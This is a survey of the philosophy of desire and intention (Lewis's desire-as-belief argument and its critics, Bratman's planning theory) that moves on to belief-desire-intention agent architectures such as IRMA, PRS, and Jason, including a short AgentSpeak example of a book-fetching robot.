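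Lewis replied that Price's equation amounts to a different view, on which $V(A) = P(G \mid A)$ and $G$ is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same initial probabilities and evidence would then all want the same things. Lewis thought this was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", because he wanted one on which such people could still want different things, but he did not try to refute it. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, suggests that Price could let $G$ be a different proposition for different people. But something must then explain why two equally well-informed people judge the world by different standards, and a Humean will say that they have different desires.

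Campbell also objects, more ambitiously, that Lewis's original proposal already contains the conditional. Let $H$ be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if $H$ were true, and trivially false that it would be good if $H$ were false, so the proposal gives $H$ a value of 1 and its negation a value of 0. Campbell combines these values with the averaging rule and step 1 to derive $P(A^\circ) = P(H \mid A)$. If that is right, nobody who accepts the proposal can treat $A$ and $A^\circ$ as separate questions the way the pool example does.

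This may only replace one refutation with another. Lewis had argued in earlier work on conditionals that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Campbell admits that Lewis could use that result here but notes that philosophers dispute it. Wolfgang Schwarz adds that such an equality can hold for one person's probabilities even if it cannot hold for every rational person's.

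### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson give a counterexample to the proposal that does not depend on step 1. Two of your friends fall overboard and may drown. You are almost certain that saving the first would be good, so the proposal sets the value of saving her at nearly 1. But saving both seems about twice as desirable, and a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the ratio, you would have to be less than 50% sure that saving one friend is good. With six friends in the water, your probability that saving one is good could be at most 1/6.

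The problem is that the proposal measures how confident you are that something is good and ignores how good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggested that a rational person instead wants things in proportion to their expected goodness:

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \cdot P(G_i \mid A)$$

Here $G_i$ is the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$. Suppose the world would be good to degree 10 if one friend were saved and to degree 20 if both were. You can be certain of both claims and still want the second outcome twice as much.

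Broome gives up the idea that a desire corresponds to any single belief, since a desire's strength now depends on probabilities spread over many levels of goodness. He also stops using the equation against Hume. He thinks both sides should accept it, because their disagreement is about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation follows from the standard averaging rule once one sorts possible worlds by value, so a Humean can accept it without conceding anything.

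### Letting "good" depend on the person

Lewis assumed that $A^\circ$ is the same proposition whoever is considering it and whatever they have learned. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. On some theories of ethics, "the pool would be good" means roughly "I approve of the pool", so it expresses a different proposition when someone else says it. On others, the right action is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities, so what "right" refers to can change as the agent learns. When the councillor speaks, Anna's probability for the *old* proposition rises to 2/3, but she may now mean a new proposition by the same words, and the probability of that new proposition can still match her desire.

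Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, because for almost any state of mind, one can find some proposition whose probability happens to equal the strength of a given desire. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move can succeed even if it is easy, and that one can use theories of rightness to determine in advance which proposition it should be. They admit that disagreement becomes harder to explain. If Anna calls the pool good and her sister denies it, each may only be reporting her own attitude, and both may be correct. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the sisters could still have something to argue about if they assume that they think alike, because a difference would then be a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

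The approval version seems to give Hume's opponents little of what they wanted. Anna's belief that she approves of the pool may match her desire for it, but only because the belief is about her own attitude. The belief does not explain how she came to have that attitude.

### Whether learning that something is true changes its value

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 1. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which $V(A)$ is usually taken to measure how welcome the news of $A$ would be. If you already know $A$, hearing it tells you nothing new, so $V(A)$ should be neutral.

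Jeffrey's theory gives this result if a trivial truth, such as "either it will rain or it won't", always has a value of zero. The averaging rule then implies

$$V(A)P(A) + V(\text{not-}A)P(\text{not-}A) = 0$$

Suppose Anna thinks her neighbour has an even chance of recovering from an illness, and she values his recovery at 5 and his failure to recover at −5. If she comes to think his chance of recovery is 90%, the values become 1 and −9. The difference is still 10, but good news would now please her less and bad news would upset her more. Once she is certain he has recovered, the value of his recovery is zero.

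This is a good account of news, but it is hard to reconcile with the original proposal. If $V(A)$ always falls to the neutral point when Anna learns $A$, and still equals her probability that $A$ is good, then she must become equally confident in the goodness of everything she learns, whether it is a recovery or a death. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting claims about goodness change their content as people learn, much as Hájek and Pettit do. They insist that the ranking of worlds by goodness can stay fixed while the numbers change. But they must give up the ordinary thought that Anna can be sure her neighbour has recovered and still regard his recovery as very good, with the same number representing both its goodness and her desire.

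Another response is to change the decision theory. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, strengthen Lewis's result and suggest that an anti-Humean could adopt causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. They also suggest that the result may apply only to impossibly idealised agents, or that what anti-Humeans mean may not be expressible in decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the drowning friends example refutes the simple causal version too, since saving both would still bring about roughly twice as much good.

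### Gregory's beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory defends the view that desires are beliefs without using Lewis's equation. *Desire as Belief* (Gregory 2022), a short account of his 2021 book of the same name, argues that to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about. Gregory chooses reasons over goodness partly because of David Velleman's example of Satan, who wants what he himself considers evil but may still think he has reasons to pursue it.

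Gregory holds that the strength of a desire depends on how weighty you take the reason to be, not on how sure you are that you have one. If Anna is certain that she has a slight reason to go swimming, her desire to swim will be weak. Lewis's theorem therefore does not apply to Gregory's view as it stands. To allow for uncertainty about how weighty a reason is, Gregory could use an average like Broome's.

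Gregory's main argument combines the Humean premise that only desires, together with beliefs about means, can motivate anyone with the anti-Humean premise that beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate too. He concludes that those beliefs are desires. He therefore accepts the Humean theory's claim that every action needs a desire, but rejects its claim that desires and beliefs are distinct. Smith could accept both of Gregory's premises, however, and say that beliefs about reasons motivate by *producing* desires. Gregory needs a further argument for preferring his own explanation, and he appeals to its simplicity.

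He also argues that his view explains why it is rational to act on desires. Believing you have a reason to visit your father counts in favour of visiting him, and wanting to visit him seems to count in the same way, as one would expect if the desire is the belief. *Desire as Belief*, a review of the book in the journal *Mind*, questions whether desires do count in this way. Someone may want a latte much more than she wants to spend the money on food for a homeless person, and it is not obvious that this makes buying the latte the rational choice.

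People often say that they have a reason to do something but don't want to. Gregory thinks "I don't want to give to charity" usually means "I want not to give", which reports a second, opposing desire rather than the absence of a desire to give. The reviewer doubts that this covers every case. For example, Kunal is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen, but he goes because he thinks he has most reason to. He admits to some desire to help, but says that his belief about reasons is what really moves him.

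The reviewer finds the opposite case harder for Gregory. A thirsty man sees a vat of red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie and feels a strong pull to drink it, even though he knows it is paint and is convinced he has no reason to drink it. Gregory can point out that beliefs sometimes persist after a person has rejected them. Gregory (2021), in *Alex Gregory's "Desire as Belief"*, gives the example of someone who sincerely says that women and men are intellectual equals but does not always act accordingly. Still, it is odd to suppose that the thirsty man also believes he has a weighty reason to drink paint. His state seems more like seeing a stick in water as bent while knowing it is straight.

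McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, likewise argues that Gregory overestimates how much desires respond to evidence, and prefers the view that a desire involves something like a perception of value. Gregory objects that people criticise desires, but not appearances, as irrational. He could also deny that the pull towards the paint is a desire, as he does for bodily feelings such as thirst. He already holds that many animals have only desire-like states. But the more of these cases he excludes, the closer his theory comes to covering only the desires that already behave like beliefs.

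## Intentions and plans as states distinct from desires

Bratman's planning theory starts from the difference between wanting something most and having decided on it. Anna might want most to spend the afternoon at the library, yet still be seriously considering a concert held at the same time. Once she intends to go to the library, she stops weighing the concert and starts looking up buses. Bratman argued in 1987 that this change is more than a desire getting stronger.

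He calls intentions conduct-controlling. A desire influences what Anna does alongside her other desires, whereas an intention will normally produce the action when the time comes, unless she changes her mind. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, distinguishes this control over action from the role intentions play in reasoning. An intention keeps a question settled and gives Anna a starting point for further reasoning. If she intends to take a bus and looks at the timetable, she can then form an intention to take a particular bus.

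The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists several advantages of the ability to commit oneself in advance. Anna can decide calmly in the morning what to do at a later moment when she will be rushed or tempted. She can take on a months-long project, relying on her later self to continue it. Her sister can arrange to meet her at the library. Bratman and colleagues add that Anna can base her other decisions on the assumption that she will be there.

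### Partial plans

Plans would be much less useful if they had to be complete. Nobody can foresee all the details of next month, so working them out now would mostly be wasted effort. Bratman and colleagues distinguish two ways a plan can be partial. A temporally partial plan covers some hours and not others. Their example is an agent who plans to lecture until noon, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and collect her child from school, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school trip. A structurally partial plan fixes an end but leaves the means open, as when she plans to buy the book but has not decided how to pay for it.

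Leaving the means open affects which plans conflict. Suppose the agent also plans to spend all her cash at lunch. She can still buy the book with a credit card if she hasn't decided how to pay, but if she already intends to pay for it in cash, she cannot carry out both plans. The more detail she adds early on, the more of her other options she rules out. The lunch plan also means she can't choose cash when she later decides how to pay for the book.

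### Norms on intentions

Anna may want both to go to a party tonight and to stay home, but it would be irrational for her to intend both. Bratman claims that intentions, unlike ordinary desires, face "distinctive rational pressures of consistency and coherence" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of his 2018 essay collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*).

Anna's plans are consistent only if she could carry them all out together in a world where her beliefs are true. The party and the evening at home fail this test. So does an intention to borrow the novel at seven if she believes the library closes at six, though she can still wish she could. She can't escape the norm by keeping two conflicting intentions apart in her mind. Bratman holds that if it would be irrational to intend *A and B* together, it is irrational to intend *A* while also intending *B*.

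Means-end coherence requires Anna to fill in the steps she believes her plan needs in time to carry it out. On Monday she may intend to read the novel on Saturday without knowing how she will get it. If she still doesn't know on Saturday afternoon, when the shops are about to close, she has failed to meet this requirement. A desire alone to read it could last for years without her doing anything about it.

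Philosophers usually discuss a simpler version of this norm, on which anyone who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary must either intend the means or give up the end. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, another review of Bratman's collection, points out that an end rarely has only one possible means. If the bookshop is shut, Anna can usually try somewhere else. Bratman also thinks that intentions should be fairly stable, which raises the separate question of when to abandon one.

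The consistency norm faces a difficulty when people try for two things and expect at most one. Suppose there is only one copy of a novel in the county, and Anna requests it from both the town library and the university library, knowing that only one can lend it to her. This seems sensible. If the town library lends it to her, she will have borrowed it there intentionally. So if people always intend what they do intentionally, she intended to borrow it there, and by the same reasoning she intended to borrow it from the university library.

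Bratman answers cases like this by saying that Anna intended only to *try* each library, guided by a desire to succeed. Hugh McCann objects that this introduces another state very like an intention. One alternative is to accept that Anna intended both and say that other considerations can outweigh the norm. Intentions would then be a little more like desires, but conflicting intentions, unlike conflicting desires, would still need a justification.

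### Equally good options

In an old philosophical example, Buridan's ass starves between two equally tempting bales of hay. In Bratman's version, as Tolvanen describes it, a driver heading for San Francisco has equally good reasons to take Route 101 and Route 280. She picks 101, which means turning right at Page Mill Road. Her desires are still tied, but she has settled the question and can plan her turn.

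Cases like this are a problem for Donald Davidson's account of intention. In 1963 he tried to do without a separate state of intending, by treating talk of the intention with which someone acts as only a redescription of her action in terms of what she wants and believes. He later saw that this left out people who intend to do something but have not begun, such as someone who intends to review a book she has yet to open. He then identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. If this means that the action is better than any alternative, the driver cannot intend to take either route. If it means only that the action is no worse than the alternatives, she can intend to take both routes, though she knows she can take only one.

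Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson by suggesting that people in this position can drift until one option stands out, as Buridan's ass may find itself slightly nearer to one bale. But drifting will not help when the options are too different to rank. For example, someone who cannot decide between becoming a lawyer and a musician may be just as undecided after hearing that lawyers earn slightly more than she thought.

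Bratman also thinks that if the driver compares the routes again at Page Mill Road, where her reasons will still be tied, switching to 280 would be irrational because of her earlier intention alone. This is less convincing. Switching once is harmless if it takes no extra time or effort, and she gets into trouble only if she keeps switching. The case does show that she needs some state to settle the matter when her reasons don't, but it doesn't show what that state consists of. An opponent could say that picking 101 gave her a slightly stronger desire to go that way.

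### Whether intentions consist of desires and beliefs

Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that to intend something is, roughly, to want it more than any alternative and believe that you will do it. Alfred Mele's example of Alan is a problem for this proposal. Alan wants to humiliate Carl at a party more than he wants anything incompatible with doing so. He thinks humiliating Carl would be wrong and decides to resist the urge. But he has resisted only about a quarter of such urges before, so he expects to give in. On Audi's account he intends to humiliate Carl, though he has just decided not to.

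In his early work, David Velleman gave belief a larger role. He described an intention as an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment with the help of a general desire to know what one is doing. Bratman objects that this desire would also motivate people to fulfil expectations that are not intentions. Someone who expects to trip over a step, for instance, would have a motive to trip over it.

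Michael Ridge instead adds a desire not to deliberate any more unless new and relevant information comes to light. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, thinks people with this desire would keep checking whether they had started deliberating again, because desires draw attention to whatever bears on them. Someone with nothing better to do may also lack this desire, because they don't mind thinking further about a decision they have made.

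On Sinhababu's own account, Anna intends to read the novel today if three things are true. She wants to read it. She believes that she will be in a situation where some action of hers would make reading it more likely. And she would start on that action without further practical reasoning if she believed that she was in that situation. The intention is the desire itself, and the other two conditions determine when the desire counts as an intention. King notes that this is unusual even among Humeans who reject separate intentions, since most of them identify an intention with a combination of desire and belief. Alan is a problem for this account too. If he would act on his urge at the party without further reasoning, he again counts as intending what he decided against.

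Sinhababu argues that desires can do most of what Bratman attributes to intentions. For instance, Anna's desire to get to the library makes her notice buses, which starts her reasoning about how to get there. He thinks the tendency not to reconsider intentions needs no special explanation, because people leave most of their mental states alone until something disturbs them.

He also thinks desires explain why people sometimes reconsider without learning anything new. In his example, Susie has decided to leave Robert, who steals her money, and she knows exactly how he will plead with her. When she sees him, her desire for him grows stronger and she changes her mind.

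It is harder to explain why having one intention keeps people from forming a conflicting one. Sinhababu answers that people usually believe they will do what they intend. If Anna believes that she will be at the library this afternoon, she cannot plan to be at the concert, just as someone who believes he will not be Pope at noon cannot plan to issue a papal bull then. But Sinhababu also accepts that people can intend things they do not expect to achieve, as when a basketball player shoots from behind the halfway line just before time runs out. Tolvanen observes that Sinhababu does not say what happens to conflicting intentions when people lack the belief that they will succeed.

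In an example of Bratman's, a forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe that he will. It would still be irrational for him to intend to leave them at home as well, and a belief that he will post them cannot explain why, since he has no such belief.

Richard Holton also opposes reducing intentions to beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, credits him with discussing psychological evidence that people have states with the broad features of intentions. Other philosophers had argued only that it would be rationally valuable to have such states, which doesn't show that people have them. But Sinhababu can accept this evidence, because he agrees that people have intentions and claims only that intentions are desires in a certain setting.

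A better test would be someone who keeps a resolution not to drink even though she has come to want a drink more than anything else. Sinhababu would have to say that some other desire, perhaps to keep her word to herself, was stronger. He would then need evidence for that desire other than the fact that she did not drink.

Cariani thinks this dispute hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent. Mere desires and intentions have different functions in the design, which is reason enough to represent them separately, whatever intentions consist of. Sinhababu offers his account as a description of human beings, and accepts that people could build an artificial intelligence whose intentions are not composed of beliefs and desires.

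### Whether a Humean can accept separate intentions

Smith can accept intentions without revising his account, because an intention is a state that the world is supposed to fit and so counts as a desire in his broad sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action also widely agree that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, at least in the sense in which trying to get something is a sign of wanting it.

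Sinhababu defends a stronger version of the Humean theory, on which action requires only a desire and a belief about means. This is incompatible with the claim that every action needs a separate intention. But Bratman allows that people can act intentionally without a separate intention, so even Sinhababu could accept that people have separate intentions, which help them organise their lives.

An intention would pose a real conflict with the Humean account if it could outlast every desire behind it and still produce new desires. Suppose Anna has lost all interest in the novel by three o'clock but still comes to want to catch the bus to the library because she had decided to read it. Sinhababu would have to find some surviving desire, perhaps an aversion to giving up, or admit that reasoning can produce a desire from an intention that is not itself a desire. Even that admission would do little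 to help Hume's rationalist opponents unless Anna could have reached the intention from beliefs alone.

### What gives the norms their force

One simple answer to how intentions can make actions rational is that intending to do something gives a person a reason to do it. Someone who reduces intentions to desires can explain this easily. Mintoff (2022) notes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* that Audi's account implies that a person who forms an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to do that more than anything else. If desires give people reasons, the intention seems to make mowing the lawn rational.

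Bratman rejects this answer. Suppose Anna has a fever and ought to stay in bed, but foolishly decides to go to the party. If her decision gave her a new reason to go, that reason might be enough to outweigh her reasons to stay in bed, and she could make a bad choice rational just by making it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The answer also makes the norms too weak. Other reasons can outweigh a reason to go, but they do not seem to excuse Anna if she still intends to go while refusing to do what she knows is necessary. Bratman's objection still allows intentions to give reasons where the action would have been rational anyway, as when the driver picks 101.

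To avoid bootstrapping, Bratman adopted John Broome's idea that the norm forbids a *combination* of states: intending the end, believing that a certain means is necessary, and not intending that means. If Anna believes that she can get to the party only by taxi, she can satisfy the norm either by intending to take one or by dropping her intention to go. Her foolish intention to go therefore gives her no reason to call a taxi. But this does not explain what is wrong with the combination.

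Gilbert Harman, Velleman and Kieran Setiya try to explain the norms of consistency and means-end coherence on intention by appealing to norms on belief, a view known as cognitivism. They think that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Harman observed that a man who says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery must be joking, since people expect to do what they plan to do. If Anna intends both to go to the party and to stay at home, on this view she has inconsistent beliefs about her evening. If she intends to go and believes that she will get there only by taxi, but does not believe that she will take one, she has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from her beliefs. This would explain why the norms are strict, because a person cannot justify contradictory beliefs by pointing to the advantages of each.

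The forgetful man is a problem for cognitivists as well, since he intends to post the bills without believing that he will. Setiya suggests that an intention need only make a person more confident that she will do the thing than she would otherwise be. But someone can consistently be 40% confident of each of two incompatible things, so this weaker claim does not explain why she should not intend both.

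According to Millgram, Bratman also objects that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Anna might think she has decided to take a taxi when she has only considered it. Her beliefs that she will take one and that she will reach the party are coherent, but her plan is faulty because it does not include the taxi.

Cognitivists also have to explain what entitles Anna to the belief. She decides to go because the party will be fun, which is not evidence that she will go. Paul Grice objected that if deciding were a way of forming beliefs, it would be a kind of licensed wishful thinking. Velleman replies that she may form a belief without prior evidence if she knows that it will be true and that she will have enough evidence once she has formed it. Critics compare this to a man who believes without evidence that he can jump a chasm, because he knows that the belief will make him succeed.

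Bratman's original explanation of these norms was practical. People whose plans are consistent and coherent will, in the long run, get more of what they rationally want. A Humean could welcome this, because it justifies the norms by the desires they help to satisfy. But it justifies only a general habit, which may not help in a particular case. If the benefits of the habit give Anna a reason to follow it every time, her foolish decision to go to the party gives her a reason to go after all. If they do not, she has a good reason to keep up a habit that sometimes makes her reason badly. Millgram compares someone who sticks to a plan when reconsidering would improve the choice to a "rule-worshipper", who obeys a rule even when breaking it would do more good. This is less of a problem for the designer of an artificial agent, who can choose a habit because it works well on average.

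Bratman has since added that planning is part of how people govern their own lives, and that they value governing themselves for its own sake. Anna would then have a reason to follow the norms on every occasion. Millgram doubts that most people care so much about governing themselves, since they have children, take jobs under capricious employers and enjoy novels about uncontrollable passion. He also points out that a battalion commander acting on orders still has to plan coherently. A commander who fails to do so seems to make the same mistake as someone who plans her own life incoherently, so self-government cannot be the whole explanation.

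Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think that the norms are a myth and that Anna's reasons depend on what is worth doing. If she has good reason to go to the party, she has reason to take the taxi that will get her there, and if she ought to stay in bed, she should give up the plan. On their view, nothing further is wrong with a mismatch between her intentions. The view also avoids bootstrapping, because her foolish decision does not affect what is worth doing.

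The myth view is less persuasive when the options are equally good. If the driver intends to take 101 and also intends to take 280, neither intention is mistaken by itself, yet something seems wrong with having both. Raz and Kolodny can say that she has reason to reach San Francisco and that her conflicting intentions may leave her stuck at the junction. But if she knows that she will drop one of the intentions in time, Raz and Kolodny would have to say that she has made no mistake. Bratman would still call her irrational, but his practical explanation gives her little reason to care, because the conflict will not stop her from getting what she wants.

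## How a belief-desire-intention program runs

A program based on Bratman's theory needs procedures that form intentions, act on them and discard them when they are no longer useful. Bratman, Israel and Pollack described one set of procedures in 1988, in a design now called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). Most BDI programs that people have used draw more on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1986.

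### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues wanted to combine two kinds of reasoning that researchers had mostly studied separately. AI researchers wrote planning programs that did means-end reasoning, but they usually assumed that nothing else would change in the meantime. Decision theorists studied how to choose between alternatives, but they took the list of alternatives as given and usually left out the time it takes to compare them.

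The 1988 design has four processes and four stores, which hold the agent's beliefs, desires, plan library and adopted plans. Suppose Anna intends to read a novel today and to meet her sister at four o'clock.

1. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete her partial plans, and proposes the library and the bookshop as places to get the novel. It can run at any time, but it must run before the plan is in danger of failing for lack of a means.
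2. The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in her beliefs, whether or not they help with anything she already intends. When Anna hears about a free concert at four, it proposes going. It can also propose ways to avoid a new threat.
3. The filter compares each option with her adopted plans. It rejects the concert because she is meeting her sister then, although a separate override can reopen the question for certain kinds of option.
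4. Deliberation weighs the options that remain, here the library and the bookshop, and adds the chosen one to her plans as an intention.

The filter saves time only if checking an option takes much less time than deliberating about it. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can often do quickly. A filter this simple will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through options that are incompatible, or "clogged" and block options that are compatible. For example, a filter that checked only for overlap in time would stop Anna from listening to an audiobook on the bus.

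The design also covers abandoned plans. If the bookshop has closed down, Anna's plan to read the novel has a gap, and the means-end reasoner looks for another way to fill it. If she had planned a swim for its own sake and the pool is shut, no larger plan has a gap. But she may still want to swim, and this desire can lead her to deliberate again when an opportunity arises.

### The 1995 interpreter

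Rao and Georgeff thought the 1988 design was too abstract to be useful in practice. Their own design stores beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures and keeps a queue of events. An event can be external, such as a change in the wind, or internal, such as a change in the agent's intentions. After setting its initial state, the interpreter repeats seven steps.

1. It reads the event queue and generates a list of options.
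2. It deliberates, selecting some of the options.
3. It adds the selected options to the agent's intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, it executes that action. Each action is atomic, which means that the interpreter treats it as a single indivisible step.
5. It adds any external events that occurred during the cycle to the queue.
6. It drops desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled.
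7. It drops desires and intentions that have become impossible.

Suppose this loop controls the part of an air-traffic system responsible for one aircraft, and it receives a report of a stronger headwind. Its options might be to ask the pilot to speed up or to fly a shorter path. It selects the first, records the intention and sends the request. The interpreter drops the intention in step 6 if the aircraft reaches the required speed, or in step 7 if the aircraft turns out to be flying as fast as it can already. In the second case, it can consider the shorter path in a later cycle.

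The loop has no separate filter. Rao and Georgeff instead require every update to the three data structures to respect certain compatibility conditions, such as consistency among the agent's intentions. This requirement is one reason they say the loop is not practical as it stands. The loop assumes that beliefs, desires and intentions are logically closed, so an agent that believes several things also believes everything that follows from them. No computer can list all these consequences, so the program would have to work out whether a given statement follows. In a sufficiently expressive logic, no procedure can answer every question of this kind, which is why Rao and Georgeff call the necessary proof procedures "not computable".

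Even when a proof exists, finding it can take an unpredictable amount of time, and the aircraft keeps moving while the program searches. Rao and Georgeff therefore suggest using theorem provers to study an agent's behaviour in advance, but not to run the agent. They also point out that the abstract loop doesn't explain how to generate options or deliberate quickly enough.

### How PRS and dMARS simplify the loop

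PRS and its successor dMARS (distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System) use the same main loop but leave out much of the logic. PRS is simpler than the ideal described by the abstract loop, but its designers did not arrive at it by simplifying that loop, which came later.

The first simplification is that the program's beliefs can only be simple facts about the current state of the world, such as "the library is open" or "the library is not open". The program cannot store "either the library or the bookshop has the novel", or "if it is Sunday, the library is closed". It can then check a belief just by looking it up, but it loses information that a person would find useful. If someone tells Anna that one of the two places has her book, she can try one and then the other, but the program has no way to record what she was told.

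Plan recipes are also a special kind of belief in these systems. Each recipe has an invocation condition, which is the event that triggers it, and a precondition, which must hold before the program can use it. Its body lists actions to perform and subgoals to achieve. The program looks for recipes that match the event and the situation, so it doesn't have to construct a new plan while the world is changing.

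The interpreter stores an intention as a stack of recipes. When it reaches a subgoal in one recipe, it puts a recipe for the subgoal on top of the stack and returns to the first recipe after finishing the second. Most programming languages keep track of unfinished procedures in the same way. An agent can have several stacks, which may run in parallel, wait for some condition or run in a set order. The stack fits Bratman's idea of a partial plan, because the interpreter does not choose a recipe for a subgoal until it reaches that subgoal.

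PRS can also wait until the end of each cycle to post the events that report changes to the agent's intentions. This lets the programmer control which of these changes reach the option generator, and so how firmly the agent keeps to its intentions.

### A goal, a failure and a recovery in Jason

In 1996, Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small abstract language based on PRS and dMARS. Its best-known implementation is Jason, which runs in Java. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains that AgentSpeak has no built-in mechanism for updating beliefs, and that Jason adds one that uses what the agent perceives.

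Imagine a robot that fetches books for Anna, with a library of three recipes and a rule for recovering from failure:

```
// borrow
+!have(Book) : open(library) & stocks(library, Book)
    <- !at(library); borrow(Book).

// buy
+!have(Book) : stocks(bookshop, Book)
    <- !at(bookshop); buy(Book).

// travel
+!at(Place) : true
    <- go(Place).

// retry
-!have(Book) : true
    <- !have(Book).
```

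In each recipe, the triggering event comes before the colon, where `+!` marks a new goal and `-!` the failure of a goal. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is what the robot must believe for the recipe to apply. The body follows the arrow, and an exclamation mark there marks a subgoal.

The robot perceives that the library is open and that both the library and the bookshop have the novel. Anna asks for the novel, which creates the event `+!have(novel)`. The interpreter first finds the relevant recipes, *borrow* and *buy*, whose triggers match the event. It then checks which of them are applicable, meaning that their contexts agree with the robot's beliefs. Both are, and by default Jason picks *borrow* because it comes first in the program. The interpreter puts *borrow* on a new intention stack and carries out one step, the subgoal of being at the library, which creates another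 event.

In the next cycle, the new event matches *travel*. The interpreter puts *travel* on top of *borrow*, and the robot sets off. Jason carries out only one step of one intention in each cycle, so the robot can respond to other events during the journey. When the robot arrives, *travel* is complete, so the interpreter takes it off the stack, and *borrow* is ready for its next step.

But the library has closed early. The robot no longer perceives that the library is open, so Jason removes that belief, and the attempt to borrow the novel fails. The failure creates the event `-!have(novel)`, which triggers *retry*, and *retry* posts the original goal again. *Borrow* is still relevant but no longer applicable, because its context is false. The interpreter therefore chooses *buy*, and the robot goes to the bookshop and gets the novel. The stack is then empty, and Jason removes the intention.

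The programmer compared borrowing with buying in advance and put *borrow* first, so the program doesn't weigh the two as it runs, the way Anna might. The programmer also has to anticipate failures, since *retry* would keep posting the goal forever if neither place could supply the book.

Jason treats a goal as achieved when the recipe for it finishes. If the bookshop sold the robot the wrong book and reported a successful sale, Jason would drop the intention even though Anna still had no novel. The 1995 loop would drop an intention as successful only if the agent believed it had fulfilled it. A Jason programmer can get closer to this by ending the recipe with a check that the robot has the right book.

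### Wooldridge's textbook loop

In *Practical Reasoning Agents*, Payne (2013) builds up Wooldridge's textbook loop in several versions. In the fourth, the agent observes the world and revises its beliefs. It generates options, filters them to choose its intentions, and makes a plan. It then performs the first action of the plan, observes again, and checks whether the rest of the plan would still work. If not, it makes a new plan for the same intentions.

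Suppose the robot learns halfway to the library that the library has closed. The textbook agent would check its remaining plan, find that it was no longer sound, and make a new one. In Jason, the robot would walk all the way to a locked door, because Jason checks a recipe's context only when choosing the recipe. The programmer could prevent this by adding a rule that is triggered when the robot stops believing that the library is open.

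The two designs also find their plans differently. Payne illustrates planning with STRIPS, a program that controlled a robot called Shakey. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed STRIPS in 1971. It describes each action by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Afterwards, the arm is holding the block and is no longer empty.

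A STRIPS plan is correct if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. If block C is on block A and the goal is to have B on C, the planner can find a sequence in which the arm moves C to the table, picks up B and puts it on C. Nobody has to write that sequence beforehand, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the length of the plan, whereas looking up a recipe stays fast. The textbook loop can get its plans from either a planner or a recipe library.

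### What became of desire

In the 1988 design, a desire can outlast the plan for satisfying it, as when Anna still wants to swim after finding the pool shut. The robot has no separate store of desires. Its wish for the novel, if it counts as one, exists first as an event and then as the stack of recipes that the event triggers. Without *retry*, the goal would disappear when *borrow* failed, and the robot would not go back the next morning.

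Jason's goals also have no strength. The robot either has the goal of getting the novel or does not have it. If Anna asked for a novel and some heart medicine, the program above could not record that she wanted the medicine more. A programmer could write a rule that makes the robot get the medicine first, but that rule would not measure how much the robot wanted each thing.

Some related systems do use numbers or moods. Payne describes JAM, a version of PRS in which a recipe can have a numerical utility, and the agent chooses the option with the highest value. In *VEsNA-Pro*, Gatti, Casale and colleagues (2026) extend AgentSpeak(L) with "propensities", such as temperament and mood, which affect the agent's choice of recipes and intentions. The agent's actions can also change its mood. They tested this with a video game company to make characters behave more differently from one another. These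 additions influence which option the agent chooses, as a strong desire would, but they do not by themselves give it a lasting record of things it wants and has not pursued.

Rao and Georgeff had already allowed for part of this change in 1995, when they noted that a system might work out its objectives as needed instead of storing them. They thought beliefs had to be stored because a single observation cannot reveal the whole environment. In Wooldridge's loop, too, a function calculates the agent's "desires" each time from its current beliefs and intentions, so whatever makes one outcome attractive and another unattractive must be inside that function.

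The goals in Jason do not quite match the definition of goals as jointly consistent, either. If the robot receives separate requests to be at the library and at the pool at noon, Jason can start a stack for each. The robot may then alternate between steps towards the library and steps towards the pool. The filter in the 1988 design would have caught the conflict, but in Jason the programmer has to prevent it.

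A new belief can also lead directly to a goal. A programmer might write a rule that says "when you learn that the neighbour's medicine has run out, adopt the goal of fetching more". The program need not contain a separate desire that the neighbour stay well. Hume's opponents could call this a belief that gives rise to a motive, while a Humean could call the rule itself a standing desire, and inspecting the code will not show which is right.

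### Air traffic and air combat

OASIS, the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff described, had a separate agent for each arriving aircraft. Other agents put the aircraft in order, modelled the wind, coordinated the system and checked flight paths. Up to seventy or eighty agents could run at once, producing instructions for the staff managing traffic flow. During its trials at Sydney airport, OASIS received live radar data.

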